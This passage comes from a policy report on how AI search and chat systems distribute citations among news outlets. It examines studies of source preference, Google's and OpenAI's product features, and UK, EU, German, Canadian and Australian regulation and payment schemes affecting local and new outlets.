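The two studies agree more than they seem to, because in both, telling the model to ignore a name failed and giving it another basis for its choice worked. The subject probably matters too. A shopper's request depends on a few facts such as price, and one sentence can supply a substitute for a missing fact. Khan and colleagues asked which article best met journalistic standards, and an outlet's record is evidence of that. A narrower instruction, such as to prefer articles that quote their own interviews, might work better, but neither study tested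 one on news.

Companies can also reduce this preference through training. Song and colleagues tested three small models, which chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54–63% of the time when the products were equally good. After the researchers trained the models on 5,000 choices in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, the rate fell to 50–52%.

Balanced training for news would require pairs of articles whose quality someone had judged without seeing the outlets' names. Sixty outlets make 1,770 possible pairs, so most pairs would have few examples. If some outlets are more accurate than others, balanced training would also teach the model to ignore a useful clue, the outlet's name.

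### Naming and linking to outlets

Choosing sources more fairly helps an outlet less if readers never see its name. In the web-search part of the McGill audit, Bridgman and Owen found that 52% of answers to general questions linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. They then tested questions that named the outlet and asked for citations.

| Model | Linked to a Canadian news site, general question | Linked when the question named the outlet and asked for citations |
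|---|---|---|
| Grok | 45% | 91% |
| ChatGPT | 29% | 59% |
| Gemini | 69% | 69% |
| Claude | 66% | 64% |

The high naming rates in these answers are less impressive because the question had already supplied the name. Bridgman and Owen conclude that the lack of names in ordinary answers is a design choice. An AI company could have its system name the source of each main finding in the sentence that reports it, though this would make answers slightly longer. The company would also have to check the names, since a wrong one can attribute an error to a newspaper that didn't make it.

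OpenAI has made some links harder to find. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's Sources button sometimes moves into a three-dot menu, so readers need an extra click to see the list. OpenAI has promised more to licensed partners such as *Le Figaro*, which is already well known. Under a deal announced on 18 November 2026, ChatGPT will show summaries and excerpts of the newspaper's journalism with links to the stories.

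### Letting readers choose their outlets

Google's Preferred Sources feature lets people pick the sites they want to see more often. It began in the Top Stories box, and in May 2026 Google extended it to AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to a Google statement quoted by Press Gazette, a chosen site is more likely to appear in Top Stories, while in AI answers its links can carry a "preferred" badge. As Google describes it, the feature changes how a link looks in an AI answer but not whether it appears. Even in Top Stories, a chosen site benefits only if it has fresh and relevant reporting, according to Search Engine Journal.

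People had chosen nearly 90,000 sites as Preferred Sources by December 2025 (Google, *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*). The total had passed 200,000 by April 2026 (Google, *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages*, 2026) and 600,000 by August (Loew, *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*, 2026). Google says the sites range from local blogs to global news organisations.

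These totals count each site once, however many people chose it. If ten newspapers each had a million selections and every other site had one, the ten would have 94% of all selections, and Google could still report 600,000 sites. Google's *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search* adds that more than half of early testers chose at least four sites. That leaves room for a local newspaper after the big names, but it doesn't show that people chose one.

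Google also says that people click on a site twice as often after choosing it. The feature makes those links more prominent, but people also choose sites they already like, and Google describes no comparison group to separate the two effects. Publishers can't check the effect themselves. *The Guardian*'s search strategist told Digiday that publishers can count clicks on their own "add us" buttons but can't see how many people then choose the site.

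In total numbers, the feature almost certainly favours outlets that people already know, because a reader has to search for a site by name in Google's settings or press a button on the site's pages. Press Gazette names the *Telegraph*, *The Guardian* and the *Daily Mail* as the first to adopt the new button. If 1% of readers press it, a newspaper with five million readers gains 50,000 selections and a county newspaper with 3,000 readers gains 30. That preserves the existing gap in audience. The 30 selections could still matter, because they make the county newspaper more likely to reach the people who follow county news.

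The Decoder objects that the feature shifts responsibility for quality from Google to its users. Any site that publishes fresh content is eligible, so the Kalamazoo Beacon could put up a button too. OpenAI may leave users less to decide. Arnould (2026) reports in *OpenAI's 2026* that Varun Shetty, the company's head of media partnerships, listed personalisation among its priorities for the year. If ChatGPT inferred people's tastes from their past conversations, the outlets it had already shown them would probably benefit most.

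A newly opened newsroom has few readers to add it as a preferred source on Google. Google could help by suggesting outlets near users, including new ones, when they open the settings page. It would then have to decide which sites count as local news, and sites that imitate local newsrooms would also apply to be included.

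## What law and public policy can do

AI companies can drop any of these product changes whenever they like. Britain and the European Union have begun to require some changes, mainly for Google and ChatGPT.

| Measure | Company | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK publisher requirement | Google | In force since 3 December, with page-by-page controls due by 3 March 2027 |
| UK fair ranking requirement | Google | Google must comply by 17 December |
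| UK search choice screen | Google | Proposed, with responses published in October |
| EU competition case on AI and publishers' content | Google | Opened in December 2025 and still open in May 2026 |
| EU order to share search data | Google | Binding decision made in July 2026 |
| EU duties on systemic risk | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Apply from January 2027 |

None of these measures specifies how AI systems should divide citations among news outlets, so any effect on concentration will be indirect.

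### Britain's right to opt out

In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google had "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator set rules for Google's conduct there. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app without losing their place in ordinary search. The controls also cover training, though Google doesn't have to remove what its models have already learned. It can't get around an opt-out by paying another company to crawl the site, but it can use open-source datasets that contain the same pages.

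The requirement helps publishers that wanted to leave AI Overviews but needed to stay in search. Whether it helps a small outlet depends on what Google shows after the outlet leaves AI Overviews.

Each publisher has a reason to stay in Google's AI Overviews, although all of them would gain by leaving together. Suppose a newspaper would get 100 visits from a set of searches without AI Overviews. At the average rates in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews would cut that to 62 visits, about 5 of them from links in the summaries. If the newspaper opted out alone, Google could write the summaries from other sources, and the newspaper might be left with 57 visits. If every source opted out and the summaries disappeared, it would get all 100 visits back. The loss from leaving alone could be smaller, because some readers who would have clicked a link in the summary might click the ordinary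 result instead.

Opting out gives a newspaper more power when nobody else has its story. From March 2027, a county newspaper will be able to withhold its report on the maternity ward from Google's AI summaries while leaving its guide to local clinics in. Google might then have too little material for a summary, or it might write one from the hospital's announcement. When big publishers opt out, the visits they lose would probably go mostly to other large outlets, as seems to have happened with Perplexity.

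The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave publishers in any country the right to withdraw their pages from the AI answers Google shows people in the UK. It did so partly so that British publishers that withdrew wouldn't lose visits to foreign rivals that couldn't. But rivals that chose to stay would still gain visits. For answers shown elsewhere, publishers depend on Google choosing to offer the same controls. Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reported that Google would introduce them globally.

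The CMA also expects that the right to opt out will strengthen publishers' position in payment negotiations. Google has more to lose if a national broadcaster leaves than if a county newspaper does, so the best deals would probably go to established outlets. Some publishers told the regulator that they couldn't opt out in practice because AI Overviews are now so prominent, and asked it to set payment terms sooner. The CMA plans to track which types of publisher use the controls and whether Google signs more deals first, and says it will do further work on payment if necessary.

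Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, as OpenAI does. The CMA judged this about as effective as the new controls but more expensive. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) objected more broadly that the regulator's draft rules did not address the causes of Google's market power.

### Credit for the original report

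The same requirement obliges Google to take reasonable steps to credit publishers' content clearly and accurately in AI answers and to give people a clear way to reach it. Google may balance this against other aims, including page design and "source diversity". Source diversity is the closest the British rules come to addressing which outlets get cited, but Google decides how much weight to give it.

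The CMA's draft guidance referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that such sources are hard to identify and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant links, and the regulator removed the phrase. Google can therefore probably credit a national newspaper's rewrite of a story accurately without mentioning the county newspaper that did the reporting. The final rule helps outlets that Google has already chosen as sources more than outlets whose findings reach Google through other sources.

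Google must also tell publishers how often their pages appear in its AI features and how often people click on them, and must label visits that come from those features. A county newspaper could use the labels to see whether those visitors subscribe. But it won't be able to tell whether they came from AI Overviews or AI Mode, because the CMA rejected requests for separate figures.

### What counts as fair ranking

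Under the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, in AI features as well as ordinary search. It can't consider whether a publisher advertises with Google, has another commercial agreement with it, such as a licensing deal, or has used a legal right, such as opting out. This protects outlets without deals from one possible cause of concentration. The requirement doesn't cover ChatGPT, for which the evidence that a deal may have raised citations is strongest.

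A rule against unfair treatment may do little to reduce the advantage that established outlets get from their reputation. Google (2026) told the CMA that it designs its ranking systems to show the most relevant, highest-quality results. If Google measured quality by awards, links or years of reporting, it could apply the same criteria to every outlet and still rank new ones near the bottom. Several companies asked the CMA to define "objective", and some wanted the definition to use standards that outsiders could check. The CMA replied that the plain meaning was clear enough.

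Google must give at least 30 business days' notice of changes that publishers can respond to, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes. A publisher with search specialists on staff can do more with this notice than a newspaper with three reporters can.

The complaints process also favours publishing groups. Google must notify the CMA if at least 50 publishers report harm from a change within 30 business days. Each brand or site counts separately, even if one company owns them all, so a chain with 50 local titles could reach the threshold alone, while an independent newspaper would need 49 others to report harm too. The process also excludes complaints solely about one publisher's rank falling relative to another's, although a small outlet would be most likely to notice a problem that way.

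### More choice between AI systems

The CMA has also proposed that Google's Chrome browser show a screen asking people which search service they want. The screen would have 12 places, which AI assistants could apply for (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*). Users of Chrome on desktop computers and iPhones wouldn't be able to skip it. The CMA was still analysing the responses in late October, according to its *Google’s general search services* (2026).

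A choice screen would let people pick which AI system chooses their sources. In IPPR's test, AI Overviews cited the BBC most, while ChatGPT never cited it. Carragher argues that the choice of assistant may affect concentration more than the country a reader lives in, and that people who consult several assistants see noticeably more variety. But a choice screen would help local outlets only if people moved to systems that cite them more, and nobody has shown which systems those are.

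The European Union is trying to help Google's rivals by giving them access to Google's search data. Chatbots with search functions can qualify under a July decision, according to Search Engine Journal. The decision is based on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies. The Act covers data on rankings, queries and clicks. A rival could use this data to find good local pages that its own index ranks too low. But it could also learn to copy Google's ranking, which would make the systems' citations more alike.

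### The Commission's cases against Google

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a separate competition investigation into whether Google uses publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying fairly, and whether publishers can refuse without losing search traffic. If the Commission ordered Google to offer an opt-out like Britain's, small outlets would face the same problem of opting out alone. An order to pay publishers could help small outlets more, depending on how Google had to divide the money.

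A month earlier, the Commission had opened a case about Google's policy on "site reputation abuse". Under the policy, Google demotes pages that another company places on a well-known site to benefit from that site's ranking, such as a page of discount codes on a newspaper's site. Publishers say they earn legitimate income this way. A ruling in their favour would mostly help established outlets, because advertisers have little reason to rent space on a little-known site.

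### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the risks of online services. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were already in this category.

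From January 2027, the EU's Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks, pay for independent annual audits and give approved researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that Article 34 lists harm to media pluralism among these risks. They conclude that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility.

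This measure addresses source preference more directly than any other in force or about to begin. If OpenAI found that ChatGPT almost never cited local newspapers on local questions, it could have to explain what it would do about that, such as searching local outlets first or showing the model longer excerpts. Local and new outlets could both gain. But the Act sets no minimum number of outlets and no maximum HHI, and OpenAI writes the first assessment. The company might argue that linking to a council's website serves readers well and poses no risk to pluralism.

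Lawyers also disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation applies to. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers the part that retrieves pages but not the conversational part. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the conversational part could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. The disagreement matters when someone asks ChatGPT to recommend a newspaper and it answers from training alone, without retrieving pages. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, the German legal scholar Tobias Mast (2026) finds the designation defensible but expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies it.

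Enforcement could take years. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October and fined it €200 million in May 2026. At the same pace, a fine for OpenAI would come in the second half of 2028, and the company would probably have replaced its models several times by then. And the Temu case was about illegal products, which are easier to identify than a loss of pluralism.

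### Rules written for owners

Countries have traditionally protected media pluralism by capping the number of broadcasting licences one company can hold, restricting joint ownership of newspapers and television stations, and reviewing mergers. Carragher argues that these rules are now misdirected because they are national and regulate owners, while AI systems work across borders and change which outlets are cited without any change in ownership.

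In the market of ten equal outlets described earlier, a merger of two would add 200 points to the HHI by owner, and a regulator could review it before it took effect. A model update that gave one outlet 37% of citations and the other nine 7% each would add 810 points to the HHI of citations, but the regulator could not review it under merger law because no outlet would have changed owners.

Twelve state attorneys general challenged the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. Carragher estimates that AI Overviews could raise concentration in American news by more than three times as much as the merger would, but the estimate assumes that visits to news outlets follow AI citations, which nobody has shown. Merger review would not cover a rise of any size caused by a model update.

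Carragher proposes extending competition law to AI systems, which "are held accountable by no media regulator". That will be less true in Europe from January, when Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, starts helping the European Commission supervise ChatGPT's compliance with its new duties. Merger rules would still be useful, because if one company bought every newspaper in a region, an AI system could cite them all equally and readers would still get news from a single owner.

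Germany's Interstate Media Treaty has covered intermediaries as well as owners since 2020. Large services that select and present other people's journalism must publish their main selection criteria, and they can't discriminate against journalistic outlets whose visibility they strongly influence. A service discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria without good reason, or if its criteria systematically and unfairly hinder certain outlets. The rule against unfair criteria could help a new newsroom that could show a system ranked outlets by age or fame with no regard to their reporting. But the outlet itself usually has to complain, and it would need evidence about a ranking it can't see.

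The rule may not cover AI answers. The treaty defines a media intermediary as a service that presents third parties' content without combining it into a single offering. A page of search links clearly qualifies. A publisher could argue that an AI answer with six links does too, while an AI company could reply that it had combined the sources into its own text.

The treaty also requires television interfaces to make public broadcasters and certain private channels easy to find. Media authorities choose the private channels based on their contribution to diversity, including regional news. A similar rule for AI answers could require a prominent link to a local outlet on local questions. That would address ranking directly and help the chosen outlets, but an outlet that opened after the authorities drew up their list would have to wait for the next one.

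### Canada's law and Meta's news block

Some governments have tried to make technology companies pay for news. Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, required the largest platforms to negotiate with news organisations over payment. Meta avoided the obligation by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada starting that August.

A year after Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in response to the Online News Act, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated that the country's news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (reactions, comments and shares) on the two platforms. Other social media didn't make up for the loss, and engagement across all platforms fell by 43%. About 30% of the local outlets that had been active on social media no longer were. These figures don't measure lost readers or income, but they show that a law meant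 to support journalism can cut small outlets off from a place where many of their readers were.

An AI company could respond to a charge on citations in the same way, and its users might not notice. Facebook had no substitute for a blocked news post, but an AI system can write an answer from foreign newspapers, Wikipedia and official websites. Copilot did something similar in the Karlstad test, answering questions in Swedish without citing any of Sweden's major commercial news outlets. A charge on each citation would also give companies a reason to cite fewer outlets.

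Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, passed in 2021, lets the government designate a platform, which must then bargain with news businesses and accept an arbitrator's decision if they can't agree. Google and Meta initially signed private deals to avoid designation. Meta announced in March 2024 that it wouldn't renew its deals, and that December the government proposed a charge that large platforms could reduce by paying publishers. Platforms would owe the charge whether or not they carried news, so blocking news, as Meta did in Canada, wouldn't save them money. The same design could work for AI companies if the charge depended on their revenue, not their citations.

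### How the formula divides the money

In Canada, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to one organisation that distributes the money mainly by the number of journalists each outlet employs. The public broadcaster CBC can get at most 7%, and private broadcasters at most 30%. Collective licensing for AI, which IPPR has proposed in Britain, would also need a formula for dividing the money, and that formula could matter as much to small outlets as the total paid.

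A hypothetical $10 million fund supports one national newspaper with 400 journalists and 100 local newspapers with four journalists each. The national newspaper gets 80% of AI citations, and the local newspapers share the rest equally.

| Formula | National newspaper | Each local newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| By citations | $8,000,000 | $20,000 |
| By journalists | $5,000,000 | $50,000 |
| By journalists, with a limit of 20% for any outlet | $2,000,000 | $80,000 |
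| Equal payments | $99,010 | $99,010 |

Paying news outlets by how often AI systems cite them would reproduce the existing concentration and give the leading outlet more money to stay ahead. It would also pay a national newspaper for rewriting another outlet's scoop. Paying outlets by how many journalists they employ would reward spending on reporting, whoever gets the link, and would help local newsrooms that AI systems use without naming. Paying every outlet the same amount would help the smallest ones most, but it would also encourage people to open sites just to collect the money, and ten sites that each promote a single candidate would get ten payments.

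Eligibility rules also affect which outlets benefit. Canada requires an outlet to employ at least two journalists, while Australia's code requires annual revenue of more than A$150,000. These tests keep out some fake outlets but also exclude one-person newsrooms and many start-ups in their first year. A fund could reserve a share of its money for new outlets and pay them after a few months of original reporting, if someone checked the reporting.

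A legal right to payment may achieve little if publishers have to negotiate one by one. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, in a response summarised in the CMA's decision, argued that this had happened under the EU's copyright directive, which let publishers refuse or charge for the use of their content but left Google with far more bargaining power. They proposed compulsory licensing instead, which would prevent large publishers from getting all the deals but would not let any publisher refuse to take part.

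### Labels, data and regular audits

Regulators can also require AI companies to give readers information about sources without telling the companies which outlets to cite. A label could show that a source is a campaign site, or that a local newspaper reported a story first. Like NewsGuard's labels, these would appear after the system had chosen its sources, so they would not change what it cites. They would be most useful against lookalike sites. They could also help careful start-ups if they gave facts such as a site's owner and funding instead of a score based on its record.

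Giving researchers access to data would help address more of the causes of this concentration, because they could compare the pages a system retrieved with those it cited. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based research and campaign group, is already using the Digital Services Act to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. From January, researchers will be able to request similar data about ChatGPT. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service.

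The right to data access may be hard to use. Germany's coordinator for the Act had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and applicants had withdrawn six, according to PPC Land. In Britain, each publisher will get figures for its own pages and the CMA will get confidential reports from Google, but neither arrangement will show outsiders how often each outlet is cited.

A regulator could commission auditors to produce such a table by asking each AI system the same questions about many places every month. If the true HHI were 1,000, they would need about 900 independent news citations to keep the average error from small samples down to 10 points. They could use Carragher's public ownership data to group outlets by owner. They would also need to count links to council websites and other official sources, which an HHI of news citations leaves out.

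An audit shouldn't set a target for the HHI. If an AI system replaced ten good newspapers, each with 10% of citations, with 20 lookalike sites, each with 5%, the HHI would fall from 1,000 to 500. Auditors would have to report reliability and the shares of local and new outlets as well as concentration.

### Objections to regulation

A government that can decide which outlets appear in AI answers can favour those friendly to it. AI systems already cite Russian and Chinese state media far more when people ask in Russian or Mandarin, and a rule in either country requiring them to cite trusted national outlets would probably raise that share further. Democratic governments can also pressure the organisations that judge news sources, as Brendan Carr's letter about NewsGuard showed.

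Some measures give governments more room than others to favour particular outlets. Banning paid favours, protecting publishers that opt out and publishing citation data don't require regulators to choose outlets, but findability rules and payment schemes require someone to choose. An independent body with published criteria and a right of appeal reduces the risk of favouritism, but a government can still replace the body's members or rewrite its criteria.

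Any scheme that gives news outlets special treatment also has to define what counts as one. The CMA avoided this by defining a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so a county newspaper and a lookalike site have the same right to opt out. That does little harm, since nobody loses if a lookalike opts out. A scheme that gives outlets money or guaranteed links needs a narrower definition, because lookalikes would benefit too. It could require outlets to name their owners, cover more than one subject and correct errors, which would exclude a lookalike such as the Kalamazoo Beacon more reliably than a minimum size would. A well-funded campaign could still meet those conditions by adding some weather and sports stories.

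In the United States, the First Amendment limits what the government can require. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority wrote that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be the platform's own expression. Neither case involved AI answers, but an AI company could use both to oppose a law that made it cite local newspapers.

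Competition law has a better chance in court than rules about which outlets an AI company must cite. The Associated Press once let its members block local competitors from joining, so some newspapers couldn't get its reports. It argued that press freedom protected it from antitrust law, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). By the same reasoning, an American court might stop an AI company from using market power to exclude publishers, even if it couldn't tell the company whom to cite. Disclosure rules would probably have a better chance than citation rules but a worse one than competition law, since courts accept some requirements to publish facts and reject others.

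The cost of compliance could also protect the largest AI companies from new competitors, because Google can pay for lawyers and audits more easily than a firm with 20 employees. European and British regulators have dealt with this by regulating only the largest services. The EU's systemic-risk duties start at 45 million monthly users, and the British requirements apply only to Google.

Google complained to the CMA that it would face heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals. The regulator accepted part of the argument and dropped a plan to make Google publish figures on the accuracy of its AI answers, partly because people couldn't have compared them with figures for other services. Because of the thresholds, a small AI search engine could ignore local outlets entirely without breaking any of these rules, though with few users it would take few readers away from those outlets.
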